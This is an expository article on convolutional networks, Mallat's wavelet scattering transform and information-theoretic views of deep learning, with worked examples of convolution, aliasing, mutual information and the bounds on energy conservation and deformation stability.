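# Wavelet scattering and information theory as explanations of deep convolutional networks

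## Convolutional networks and the two attempts to simplify them

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an artificial neural network for images and other signals that lie on a grid. It passes its input through a series of layers, each of which applies the same small filters at every position and then a simple nonlinear function. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers in the filters until the network's outputs agree with the labels on a large collection of example images. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron had this layered design in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. Most vision researchers stayed sceptical until 2012, when a CNN called AlexNet beat every earlier method on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs.

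Transformers have since taken over much of this ground. A transformer cuts an image into patches and updates each patch with a weighted mixture of the others, where the weights depend on the image itself. According to Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, transformers have increasingly replaced CNNs for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids that keep convolutional filters. Kwon, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving ConvNeXt for Efficient Convolutional Diffusion Models*, describe the same drift in image generation. CNNs hold on where hardware or data are limited. At Meta, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a transformer with 6.7 billion weights, then trained CNNs of 29 to 198 million weights to reproduce its outputs on smaller devices. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) treats CNNs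 as a strong and widely adopted baseline in that trade. And Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?*, trained 64 networks from scratch to find trees and their distance in about 1,900 rendered image pairs. Convolutional and hybrid designs did best, while three of the four plain transformers failed outright. (The test set has only five independent scenes, and no network had the large-scale pretraining on which transformers usually depend, so the ranking probably applies to small-data training and not much further.)

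Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, wrote that no comprehensive theory explained how and why deep networks work so well on real data. Two research programmes have tried to develop parts of such a theory by studying something simpler than a trained CNN. One replaces the learned filters with wavelets, fixed waveforms whose mathematics is well developed. The other keeps the trained network and summarises each layer by how much information it carries about the image and about the label.

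### One layer, then two

Write $x_j(u,k)$ for the numbers in layer $j$, where $u$ is a position on the grid and $k$ is a channel. A colour photograph is layer 0, with three channels for red, green and blue. In the notation of Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, with the bias written out, a convolutional layer computes

$$x_j(u,k') = \rho\Big(b_{j,k'} + \sum_k \sum_v x_{j-1}(v,k)\, w_{j,k'}(u-v,k)\Big), \qquad \rho(a)=\max(a,0).$$

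The filter $w_{j,k'}$ is a small block of weights, usually fewer than ten positions wide, with one slice for each incoming channel $k$. The formula multiplies these weights by the values around $u$ in the previous layer and adds up the products. Each filter produces one output channel $k'$. The bias $b_{j,k'}$ is a single number per filter, and the rectifier $\rho$ (ReLU) sets negative results to zero. The formula flips the filter before multiplying, but most software skips the flip. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that the difference doesn't matter when the filter is learned.

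Suppose a 3×3 filter, applied without the flip, has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. If black is 0 and white is 1, a black patch with a white right column gives 3, and a uniform patch gives 0. Adding a bias of −1 changes these to 2 and −1, and the rectifier then turns the −1 into 0, so the bias acts as a threshold. Mallat notes that the numbers inside trained networks are usually sparse, meaning mostly zero.

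Many layers end with pooling. Max pooling over 2×2 blocks keeps the largest value in each block of each channel, which halves the height and width. Some networks instead move the filter two positions at a time (a stride of two), which also halves the height and width.

The sizes follow from one formula, which Dumoulin and Visin derive by counting the places where a window fits. If an axis of length $i$ has $p$ zeros added at each end, a window of width $n$ that moves in steps of $s$ gives an output of length $\lfloor (i+2p-n)/s \rfloor + 1$. As an example, a network without padding receives a colour image of 14×14 pixels, and its filters move one position at a time while its pooling windows move two.

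| Step | Height × width × channels | Numbers in the layer | Weights and biases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input image | 14 × 14 × 3 | 588 | none |
| 8 filters of 3×3×3, rectifier | 12 × 12 × 8 | 1,152 | 224 |
| 2×2 max pooling | 6 × 6 × 8 | 288 | none |
| 16 filters of 3×3×8, rectifier | 4 × 4 × 16 | 256 | 1,168 |
| 2×2 max pooling | 2 × 2 × 16 | 64 | none |
| Linear classifier, four classes | 4 scores | 4 | 260 |

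The last 64 numbers are the network's final representation of the image, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Sharing filters across positions greatly reduces the number of weights. The first layer here has 216, whereas one with a separate weight for every pair of input and output numbers would need 677,376. Because the layers are stacked, each of the four positions in the last grid depends on a 10×10 patch of the image, although no filter is wider than three positions.

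### Covariance and invariance to translation

Let $L_t x(u) = x(u-t)$ be the image $x$ moved by $t$. A map $\Phi$ is covariant to translation if $\Phi(L_t x) = L_t \Phi(x)$, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Many authors call this equivariance. The map is invariant if $\Phi(L_t x) = \Phi(x)$, meaning that shifting the input leaves the output unchanged.

Convolution is covariant. The proof takes one substitution, which Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, write out before extending it to rotations and reflections. Setting $v' = v - t$,

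$$\sum_v x(v-t)\,w(u-v) = \sum_{v'} x(v')\,w\big((u-t)-v'\big),$$

and the right-hand side is the original output read at $u-t$. The bias and the rectifier treat every position alike, so they preserve the property, and so does any stack of such layers. It fails only near the borders, where a shift pushes some pixels out of the frame and brings others in. Cohen and Welling argue that covariance is more useful than invariance inside a network, because a layer of invariant features would no longer hold their relative positions: two eyes and a mouth would look the same in any arrangement.

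The final answer, though, should be invariant, since a cat three pixels to the left is still a cat. Pooling makes the output only partly invariant. If a strong response moves from the left cell of a 2×2 block to the right cell, the maximum stays the same, but if it crosses into the next block, the output changes. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example. Max pooling in pairs turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal is first shifted by one place, wrapping around at the end, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

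Zhang locates the fault by splitting pooling into two steps. The first takes a maximum at every position and is covariant, but the second subsamples by keeping every second result, which breaks covariance. After one subsampling, covariance survives only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each further subsampling doubles that spacing. In the 14×14 example, the two poolings leave exact covariance only for shifts by multiples of four in each direction, or one shift in sixteen. The underlying problem is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the remaining samples reappears as a false coarse pattern.

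Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that summing a channel over all positions gives full invariance if the network never subsamples, or if its channels vary slowly enough to be recovered from the samples that are kept. Real networks meet neither condition. Azulay and Weiss moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often the top label changed. For one version of ResNet50, a standard 50-layer CNN, the rate was 14% with crops like those used in training, and 29% with the photograph shrunk and placed on a black background. The unfamiliar layout explains part of the higher figure, but even 14% is high for a change that no person would notice.

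Zhang partly fixed this by blurring the signal slightly before subsampling. One version of the toy signal then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the other gives a constant 0.75, which is much closer than before. In ResNet50, the blur raised agreement between shifted copies by up to 2.1 percentage points and accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) instead used the signal's content to choose which grid of positions to keep, and reached 100% consistency under shifts. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) argues that this method does not handle shifts by a fraction of a pixel, and that nonlinearities also cause aliasing. New proposals still appear, such as *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026).

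### Wavelets and nonexpansive maps

A wavelet is a short waveform that oscillates, averages to zero and dies away quickly on both sides. Stretching it by powers of two and rotating it gives a family of filters that each pick out detail of one size and one direction. For example, four sizes and four directions give sixteen filters. A seventeenth filter takes a local average to capture the coarse content that the wavelets miss. With suitable wavelets, one can recover an image exactly from the filters' outputs, and for most images nearly all of those outputs are close to zero.

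A map $\Phi$ is nonexpansive if $\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\| \le \|x-x'\|$ for every pair of inputs, so that it never moves two inputs further apart. (Mallat calls such maps contractive.) The rectifier is nonexpansive. It sends 3 and −2, which are 5 apart, to 3 and 0, and it leaves 3 and 1 unchanged. A chain of nonexpansive maps is also nonexpansive, so if every layer of a deep network has this property, noise in the image can never cause a change in the output larger than the noise. But learned filters can move inputs further apart. If the linear part of each layer can double a difference, ten layers can multiply it by as much as 1,024.

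The property also does not guarantee tolerance of small warps, known as deformation stability, which needs its own condition. Shifting a finely striped image by one stripe changes nearly every pixel, so the two images are far apart, and a bound in terms of that distance is of little use.

### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable $Y$ that takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$,

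$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

If a picture shows a cat, a dog, a car or a truck with equal probability, the label has an entropy of 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits, because asking about the most common class first reduces the average number of questions.

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

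$$I(Y;T) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T),$$

where $H(Y \mid T)$ is the average entropy of $Y$ that remains once $T$ is known. It is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Suppose there are only eight possible images, all equally likely, with one by day and one by night for each of the four classes. The input $X$ then has an entropy of 3 bits, and the label $Y$ has an entropy of 2 bits. The table gives both quantities for some possible representations $T$.

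| What $T$ records | $I(X;T)$ in bits | $I(Y;T)$ in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of the eight pictures it is | 3 | 2 |
| The class | 2 | 2 |
| Animal or vehicle | 1 | 1 |
| Day or night | 1 | 0 |

Recording the class keeps all the information about the label and drops one bit about the picture. The time of day is also one bit about the picture, but recording it doesn't help predict the label.

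The data processing inequality limits what later layers can do. If a network computes $T$ from $X$ without any other access to the label, then $I(Y;T) \le I(Y;X)$. The proof expands the information that $X$ and $T$ jointly carry about $Y$ in two ways:

$$I(Y;X) + I(Y;T \mid X) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X \mid T).$$

The second term on the left is zero, since $T$ adds no information about the label once $X$ is known, and the second term on the right cannot be negative. The same argument applies from one layer to the next, and to information about the input. Once a layer records only whether the picture shows an animal or a vehicle, every later layer has at most 1 bit of information about the label, and no classifier built on these layers can be right more than half the time.

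### Why a trained network resists analysis

The number of possible inputs is the first obstacle. Even if each of the 588 numbers in the 14×14 image could take only two values, there would be about $10^{177}$ images, and Mallat says realistic inputs often have more than a million dimensions. No training set covers such a space, so a method that succeeds with thousands or millions of examples must exploit some regularity in the task. Mallat counts specifying that regularity among the field's core mathematical problems.

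The weights are also hard to describe. Mallat cites networks with more than $10^8$ of them. Training produces them through a long series of small corrections on an error surface with many local minima, so no formula gives the result. The result isn't unique either, since the eight first-layer filters of the small network above can be rearranged in any of 40,320 orders without changing the function it computes, provided the slices of the second layer's filters are rearranged to match.

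Stacking the layers adds another difficulty. Without rectifiers and pooling, the layers would reduce to a single linear map, which standard linear algebra can analyze. But even the small network has 1,408 rectifiers, each on or off depending on the image. That allows up to $2^{1408}$ patterns, and the linear map that applies to an image depends on its pattern. Changing one early filter can alter which rectifiers are on in every later layer.

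### Two simplifications and three things to explain

Fixing the filters removes the weights as unknowns. Mallat's wavelet scattering transform is a cascade of wavelet filters, nonlinearities and local averages. In its simplest version, each filter also acts on a single channel instead of summing over all of them. Every operation is then known in advance, so mathematicians can prove bounds that hold for every image. Wavelets are a reasonable stand-in for trained filters, at least near the input. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022) notes that the first layers of many CNNs trained on natural images act much like Gabor filters, which are oriented ripples under a bell-shaped window and are closely related to wavelets. The resemblance concerns the first layer, however, and a theorem about fixed filters applies to a trained network only to the extent that the trained filters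 satisfy its assumptions.

The information-theoretic approach leaves the trained network as it is and describes each layer $T$ by two mutual information values, $I(X;T)$ and $I(Y;T)$. A plot of these values during training, known as the information plane, summarizes millions of weights in a handful of curves. This summary discards a great deal, because mutual information does not change under any invertible recoding. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way therefore leaves both values unchanged, even though it destroys the neighbourhoods on which convolutional filters depend. Both values also depend on the probability distribution of real images, which nobody knows, so researchers usually substitute the finite dataset they have.

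An explanation of convolutional networks could address their architecture, their learned weights or their generalisation. Explaining the architecture means identifying properties that hold whatever the weights are. Covariance is such a property, and Chaman and Dokmanić's networks are perfectly consistent under shifts even before training. An explanation of the learned weights would show why training arrives at these filters and what they compute. An explanation of generalisation would show why a network that fits its training images also classifies images it has never processed. A theorem about the architecture holds equally for a good classifier and for a network with random weights, so it cannot explain generalisation on its own.

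Azulay and Weiss's one-pixel experiment involves the architecture, the weights and the data. Subsampling, which is part of the architecture, breaks invariance to shifts. Training on randomly shifted crops adjusts the weights to restore some of that invariance, but only for images similar to those in the training set.

Mallat's 2016 paper covers only architectures, not how weights are learned. Proponents of the information bottleneck, the theory behind the information plane, aimed at the other two targets. According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, one of the theory's claims is that generalisation depends on how much a network compresses its input. They report that later work has supported some parts of the theory and refuted others.

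## The wavelet scattering transform

The scattering transform is a convolutional network with no learned weights. In *Group Invariant Scattering*, Mallat (2011) derived it by choosing operations that would give a representation of images or sounds certain properties. The representation should stay the same when an object moves, change only slightly when the object changes shape slightly, never amplify noise, and keep the fine detail that distinguishes one image from another. Most of the difficulty is in keeping fine detail while tolerating small changes of shape. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, Bruna and Mallat (2012) developed the theory into a working method for images.

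### The deformation condition

Let $\tau(u)$ be the displacement that a warp gives to the image content at position $u$. The warped image is $L_\tau x(u) = x(u-\tau(u))$, and a constant $\tau$ gives a translation. The gradient $\nabla\tau(u)$ measures how quickly the displacement varies with position, and so how much the warp locally stretches, shears or bends the image. For example, $\tau(u) = 0.01u$ stretches the image by about 1%. The displacement grows without limit away from the origin, but the gradient is 0.01 everywhere.

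A representation $\Phi$ is stable to deformation if

$$\|\Phi(L_\tau x) - \Phi(x)\| \le C\,\|x\|\,\sup_u|\nabla\tau(u)|$$

with a single constant $C$ for all images and all small warps. Here $\|x\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and its square is the energy of the image. A constant $\tau$ makes the right-hand side zero, so the condition includes exact invariance to translation. For other warps it only limits the change to a multiple of the distortion. Full invariance to warps would go too far, as Bruna and Mallat point out, because a large enough deformation turns a handwritten 1 into a 7.

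The condition also makes classification easier. *Deep Scattering Spectrum* (Andén and Mallat, 2013), a study of audio, notes that a representation with this property responds almost linearly to small warps. The representations of slightly warped copies of a signal then lie close to a flat surface, and a linear classifier can learn to ignore the directions along it.

### Two invariants that fail

The Fourier transform writes a signal as a sum of sinusoidal waves. It assigns each frequency $\omega$ a complex number $\hat x(\omega)$, whose modulus is the strength of the wave and whose phase fixes the position of its crests. Translating the signal changes only the phases, so the Fourier modulus $|\hat x|$ is exactly invariant to translation. It is also nonexpansive and preserves the signal's energy, but it isn't stable to deformation.

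A wave packet is a short burst of ripples. If its frequency is 1000 and its bandwidth is 2, its Fourier transform occupies the range from 999 to 1001. Stretching the packet by 1% multiplies every frequency by 0.99. This moves the packet by 10, to 990, so the old and new Fourier moduli don't overlap. The squared distance between two functions that don't overlap is the sum of their energies, so the distance is about $1.41\,\|x\|$. The condition allows at most $0.01\,C\,\|x\|$, so $C$ must be at least 141. If the packet's frequency is 10,000 instead, a stretch of 0.1% also moves it by 10, and $C$ must be at least 1,410. The required $C$ grows without limit as the frequency increases, so no constant satisfies the condition.

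The instability occurs at high frequencies. The same 1% stretch moves a packet at frequency 10 by only 0.1, so the two moduli overlap almost completely. Blurring the image first would therefore remove the instability, but also the edges and textures that identify most objects.

Another approach is registration, which picks an anchor point in each image, such as the place where some filter responds most strongly, and moves the image so that the anchor lies at the origin. The result is exactly invariant to translation and discards only the position. Bruna and Mallat show that registration fails for the same reason. Moving an image doesn't change its Fourier modulus, and two images are at least as far apart as their Fourier moduli, up to a fixed constant. The packet and its stretched copy therefore stay far apart wherever the anchor is. If their ripples line up at one point, they are out of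 phase a short distance away because their frequencies differ.

### Bands that widen with frequency

The packet escaped because its new frequency lay outside a narrow band. Wavelets avoid this because their bands are wider at higher frequencies. A scattering wavelet has the form $\psi(u) = e^{i\eta\cdot u}\,\theta(u)$, a complex wave of frequency $\eta$ multiplied by a smooth window $\theta$. Squeezing it to half its width in space doubles both its central frequency and its bandwidth. A wavelet centred at frequency $\lambda$ covers a band of width about $\lambda/Q$, where $Q$ is the number of wavelets per doubling of frequency. Mallat uses one per doubling for images and eight or more for sound.

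As Andén and Mallat explain, a stretch by a fraction $\varepsilon$ moves a component at frequency $\omega_0$ by $\varepsilon\omega_0$, while the band around it has a width of about $\omega_0/Q$. The shift is therefore about a fraction $\varepsilon Q$ of the band's width at every frequency. The table compares this with a fixed bandwidth of 2.

| Frequency | Stretch | Shift | Shift ÷ fixed width of 2 | Shift ÷ wavelet band, $Q=1$ | Shift ÷ wavelet band, $Q=8$ |
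| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

For scattering to be stable under small warps, the filters' bands have to widen in proportion to frequency. *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* (Getter and Trapasso, 2026) studies image filters whose bands widen more slowly in at least one direction. Wave atoms, for instance, have bandwidths that grow like the square root of the frequency. At a frequency of one million, the band is about a thousand wide, so a stretch of 0.1% is enough to move a packet out of it. Getter and Trapasso prove that, under mild conditions, every such family has signals of unit energy and arbitrarily small smooth warps that change the first-layer output by a fixed amount. These filters are stable only for signals with limited high-frequency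 content. The result applies to several popular designs, including curvelets and shearlets, whose thin bands represent edges efficiently. Wavelets avoid this instability because only a large warp can move a packet across one of their bands.

### Why the modulus

Wavelet coefficients $x\star\psi_\lambda$, where $\star$ stands for convolution, are covariant to translation, so they move with the image. Averaging them over all positions gives an invariant, but it is zero for every image, because the average of a convolution is the product of the two averages and a wavelet averages to zero. Applying another linear operation $M$ before the average doesn't help. If $M$ is covariant, meaning that it commutes with translation, then it is itself a convolution and the average is still zero. A useful invariant therefore needs a nonlinearity.

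An operation that commutes with translation can still be unstable to small deformations. Mallat considers one that multiplies the coefficients by a wave of the opposite frequency, which shifts the band down to zero, and then corrects the phase so that the operation commutes with translation. The average is no longer zero, but it equals the Fourier modulus at the centre of the band, so it has the same instability. Because the wave has a fixed frequency, even a tiny stretch puts it out of step with the signal.

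Bruna and Mallat therefore require $M$ to commute with every small deformation, $M L_\tau = L_\tau M$. Together with a weak differentiability condition, this forces $M$ to act pointwise, meaning its output at each position depends only on the input at that position. They also require $M$ to preserve the norm and to be nonexpansive. From these conditions they conclude that $M$ must be the modulus, $Mx = |x|$, up to a constant phase.

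The modulus is not the only operation that meets these conditions. Keeping the real part of each coefficient and taking the absolute value of the imaginary part is also pointwise, norm-preserving and nonexpansive, and the average of the result is generally not zero. Mallat's final reason for choosing the modulus is that it removes all variation of phase and so gives the smoothest output. The rectifier meets the other conditions but does not preserve the norm.

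The modulus works by turning fast ripples into a slow envelope. Suppose a signal contains two waves, one of frequency 1000 and strength 1 and another of frequency 1010 and strength $a$, and both lie inside one wavelet band. The modulus of the wavelet coefficients is

$$\tfrac12\left|\hat\psi_\lambda(1000) + a\,\hat\psi_\lambda(1010)\,e^{10iu}\right|,$$

which varies at a frequency of 10, like the beating of two nearly identical musical notes. This depends on the wavelet being complex. A real wavelet gives coefficients that cross zero on every ripple, and their absolute value has a sharp corner at each crossing. The real and imaginary parts of a complex wavelet are a quarter of a cycle out of step, so one is large where the other vanishes, and the modulus follows the smooth envelope.

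### The cascade, layer by layer

For classification it is often better to have invariance only up to some chosen distance, so that the representation still records roughly where things are. The transform therefore takes local averages with a smooth window $\phi_J$ whose width is about $2^J$ pixels. The zeroth layer outputs a blurred image,

$$S_0x = x\star\phi_J.$$

The blur removes all detail finer than the window. The first layer recovers this detail with wavelets of every direction and of every scale up to $2^J$, takes moduli, and averages again:

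$$S_1x(\lambda_1) = |x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|\star\phi_J.$$

This output gives the typical strength of each kind of detail near each position. In images it comes close to SIFT, a widely used hand-designed descriptor that counts edges by direction. But the second average also loses something, namely how the envelope $|x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|$ varies inside the window. Those variations are themselves a signal with fine detail, so the same step applies to them:

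$$S_2x(\lambda_1,\lambda_2) = \big||x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|\star\psi_{\lambda_2}\big|\star\phi_J.$$

With the two waves above, the first-order average mostly reflects the stronger one. A second wavelet tuned to frequency 10 picks out the beat, and its output is proportional to $a$, the strength of the weaker wave. Each later layer treats the previous layer's envelopes in the same way. A sequence of wavelets $(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m)$ is a path, and its length $m$ is the order of the coefficient.

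In audio, extra scattering layers can keep detail that averaging removes from the first-order coefficients. Andén and Mallat find that averaging these coefficients over 190 milliseconds removes attacks and vibrato. The mel-frequency spectrogram, a standard description of sound that closely resembles a first-order scattering, is usually computed over windows of about 25 milliseconds to avoid this loss, but these windows are too short to capture longer structures. Second-order coefficients keep the attacks even with the long window.

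The architecture differs from a trained CNN in several ways. Its channels branch like a tree and never mix. Every layer contributes to the output, whereas most CNNs use only the last. Each layer also discards the phase of its wavelet coefficients, although Bruna and Mallat cite a proof that, with suitable wavelets, the signal can be rebuilt from the moduli.

### Counting the coefficients

An envelope contains mainly lower frequencies than the band it came from, so a second wavelet produces very small coefficients unless its frequency is lower than that of the first. Bruna and Mallat keep only the paths along which the frequency decreases. With $J$ scales and $K$ directions, there are $K^m\binom{J}{m}$ such paths of length $m$. The window makes each output smooth, so one sample every $2^J$ pixels is usually enough.

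For a 32×32 greyscale image, a scattering transform with 3 scales, 6 directions and 2 layers needs one sample every 8 pixels, which gives a 4×4 grid for each path.

| Order | Choices of scale | Choices of direction | Paths | Coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 288 |
| 2 | 3 | 36 | 108 | 1,728 |
| Total | | | 127 | 2,032 |

The image has 1,024 pixels, so the representation is about twice as large. Allowing every pair of wavelets at order 2 would give 324 paths instead of 108. A third layer would add 216 paths and 3,456 coefficients, so it matters how much of the signal still reaches that layer.

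### Nonexpansiveness and energy conservation

Both properties follow from a condition on the filters. At every frequency $\omega$, the squared responses of the window and the wavelets should add up to one:

$$|\hat\phi_J(\omega)|^2 + \sum_\lambda |\hat\psi_\lambda(\omega)|^2 = 1.$$

(For real images the sum takes a slightly different form, because positive and negative frequencies mirror each other.) The filters then divide the energy of a signal among themselves without creating or losing any, and the distance between two signals survives the filtering unchanged. The modulus can only reduce it, since $\big||a|-|b|\big| \le |a-b|$ for any two complex numbers. One layer is therefore nonexpansive, and so is the whole cascade:

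$$\|Sx - Sx'\| \le \|x-x'\|.$$

For the energy, write $U_nx$ for all the envelopes that enter layer $n$, starting with $U_0x = x$. Each layer outputs part of their energy and passes on the rest:

$$\|U_nx\|^2 = \|S_nx\|^2 + \|U_{n+1}x\|^2.$$

Adding up the energy across layers shows that the coefficients contain all of the image's energy exactly when the energy passed to the next layer shrinks to zero with depth. Mallat proved that it does for wavelets that satisfy a technical requirement called admissibility, and checked numerically that cubic spline wavelets satisfy it in one dimension. But images have two dimensions, and Getter (2026), in *Universal admissibility for scattering transforms*, knew of no wavelet in two or more dimensions that had been rigorously shown to satisfy it.

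Getter closed this gap in August 2026 by proving energy conservation for every set of integrable filters that divides the energy exactly and whose averaging filter doesn't vanish at frequency zero. The proof uses the fact that envelopes are never negative, so their values can't cancel out and an averaging filter always extracts something from them. The energy that a layer outputs is at least a fixed fraction of the overlap between its envelopes and slightly shifted copies of them. A shift changes the envelopes at any depth no more than it changes the original image, so for small enough shifts this overlap is almost as large as the envelopes' whole energy. If some energy kept passing to deeper layers forever, every layer would have to output at least a fixed positive amount, and the total would eventually exceed the energy of the image, which is impossible.

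The theorem guarantees only slow decay. For moderately smooth images, the energy remaining after $N$ layers is at most a constant divided by $N$. Getter also constructs filters and a very smooth signal for which the decay is slower than any exponential. *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow* (Führ and Getter, 2024) had already shown that the decay can be arbitrarily slow with wavelets and general signals. Filters with a fixed bandwidth guarantee exponential decay, but they are the worst choice for deformations.

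In practice the energy disappears quickly. Bruna and Mallat measured its distribution on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, after subtracting the mean of each image. The table gives the percentage of the energy at each order for three window sizes.

| Window | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 pixels ($J=3$) | 76.29 | 21.92 | 1.54 | 0.02 | – |
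| 32 pixels ($J=5$) | 44.6 | 45.26 | 8.9 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 128 pixels ($J=7$) | 0 | 73.37 | 21.98 | 3.56 | 0.25 |

With the 8-pixel window, a third layer would more than double the size of the representation to capture 0.02% of the energy. Averaging over a larger window loses more and leaves more for the deeper layers to recover. At every window size, paths of at most three steps with decreasing frequency capture about 99% or more of the energy, which justifies ignoring the other paths.

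*Exponential decay of scattering coefficients* (Waldspurger, 2016) explains why the energy decays quickly for one-dimensional signals. Each modulus moves the energy of a band to roughly half its frequency or lower, until the averaging filter captures it. The energy remaining after $n$ layers is therefore at most the original signal's energy above a cutoff that grows exponentially with $n$. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a few layers should be enough if the same reasoning applies in two dimensions, as Waldspurger expected. The signals with very slow decay are those with a lot of energy at extremely high frequencies.

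### Textures that only the second order separates

An order's share of the energy is a poor guide to its usefulness. Bruna and Mallat compared a photographed texture with a computer-generated Gaussian texture, a kind of filtered random noise. The two look very different but have the same power spectrum, meaning the same average energy at every frequency. They measured the squared distance between the photograph's coefficients and the noise's average coefficients, and divided it by the variance of the noise's coefficients. The ratio was 1 for first-order coefficients, so the photograph was no further from the average than a typical sample of the noise, but it was 5 for second-order coefficients.

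Scattering coefficients of order $m$ depend on a texture's statistical moments up to order $2^m$. The power spectrum contains only second-order moments, which largely determine the first-order coefficients. Second-order coefficients also depend on moments up to the fourth order, which reflect whether the texture's detail comes from a few strong edges or many weak fluctuations.

To see how this information reaches the second layer, suppose the envelope of one wavelet band takes the values 2, 0, 0, 0 at four positions in one image and 1, 1, 1, 1 in another. Both envelopes have an energy of 4, but their averages are 0.5 and 1, and constant signals at those levels have energies of 1 and 4. The remaining energy, 3 units for the concentrated envelope and 0 for the even one, passes to the second layer. In the texture experiment, the corresponding first-order difference was too small to distinguish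 from random variation.

The comparison involves a single pair of textures, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. For textures in general, the coefficients of one sample estimate the true averages well if the window is large. On the Brodatz collection of photographed textures, Bruna and Mallat found that the total variance of the coefficients falls from 85% of the energy with a 2-pixel window to 2.5% with a 128-pixel window.

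### The limit of translation invariance

With a finite window the transform is only approximately invariant to translation. Mallat proved that the difference between the coefficients of an image and those of a shifted copy vanishes as the window grows, but the proof again needed admissible wavelets. Czaja, Kolstoe and Koralov (2024), in *Translation-Invariant Behavior of General Scattering Transforms*, found a much shorter proof without that requirement, and it gives an explicit bound. If $D$ is the highest frequency that the averaging filter lets through, a shift by $c$ satisfies

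$$\|S(L_cx) - Sx\| \le 2\pi D\,|c|\,\|x\|.$$

All the filters and moduli commute with translation, so shifting the image by $c$ shifts every output by $c$. The shift multiplies each Fourier component by a phase factor, which differs from one by at most $2\pi D|c|$ at frequencies below $D$. If the window passes nothing above $D = 0.01$ cycles per pixel, a shift of one pixel changes the coefficients by at most 6.3% of the norm of the image. Doubling the window's width halves $D$ and therefore the bound, but the coefficients then record position less precisely.

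### The deformation bound

Mallat's main theorem covers warps whose gradient is at most 1/2. If the transform uses orders 0 to $m-1$, then

$$\|S(L_\tau x) - Sx\| \le C\,m\,\|x\|\left(2^{-J}\sup|\tau| + \sup|\nabla\tau|\,\max\Big(\log\frac{\sup|\Delta\tau|}{\sup|\nabla\tau|},\,1\Big) + \sup|H\tau|\right).$$

In the first term, $2^{-J}\sup|\tau|$ measures the largest displacement relative to the width of the window. This term appears because the transform is not perfectly invariant to translation. The middle term is the gradient multiplied by a logarithm that involves $\Delta\tau$, the difference in displacement between two points. The Hessian $H\tau$ contains the second derivatives of $\tau$, which measure how abruptly the stretching changes from place to place.

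If a signal of 32 samples is stretched by 1% about its centre and the window is 8 samples, the largest displacement is 0.16 samples and the first term is 0.02. The displacements at the two ends differ by 0.32, which is 32 times the gradient, so the middle term is $0.01 \times \log 32 \approx 0.035$. The Hessian is zero because the stretch is uniform, and the bracket comes to 0.055. The theorem doesn't give a value for $C$, so it establishes how the change scales with the warp but doesn't predict how large the change will be for a particular image.

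The factor $m$ appears because each of the $m$ layers adds an error when the signal is warped. Warping a signal and then filtering it gives nearly the same result as filtering it and then warping the outputs. The difference is at most a small multiple of the signal's norm, and most of the proof is devoted to bounding it. The modulus adds no error because it commutes with warps. The norm entering a layer never exceeds $\|x\|$, so the total error over $m$ layers is at most $m$ times the bound for one layer.

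The factor $m\|x\|$ overstates the effect of depth for typical images. A sharper form of the theorem replaces it with the sum of the layers' input norms. With the Caltech-101 averages for an 8-pixel window and $\|x\| = 1$, these norms are about 1, 0.49 and 0.13 for the first three orders. They add up to about 1.6, compared with $m = 3$.

The dependence on the gradient can't be improved much. Stretching an image by a fraction $s$ changes its norm by roughly that fraction, and a transform that preserves norms has to reflect the change. The theorem is still weaker than the condition at the start of this section, because of the logarithm and the Hessian. Bruna and Mallat quote a simpler bound, $C\,m\,\|x\|\sup|\nabla\tau|$, for images of limited extent and a large enough window, and treat the Hessian as negligible for regular warps. Nicola and Trapasso (2022) write in *Stability of the scattering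 transform for deformations with minimal regularity* that a bound using only the displacement, the gradient and the norm of the signal seemed out of reach. They did weaken the smoothness requirement, so that the gradient of the warp need not be differentiable as long as it varies in a controlled way. They also found rapid jitters whose displacement shrinks to zero while the coefficients still change by a fixed amount. The gradient of these jitters doesn't shrink, so they don't contradict the original condition, but they show that a small displacement alone doesn't guarantee a small change in the coefficients.

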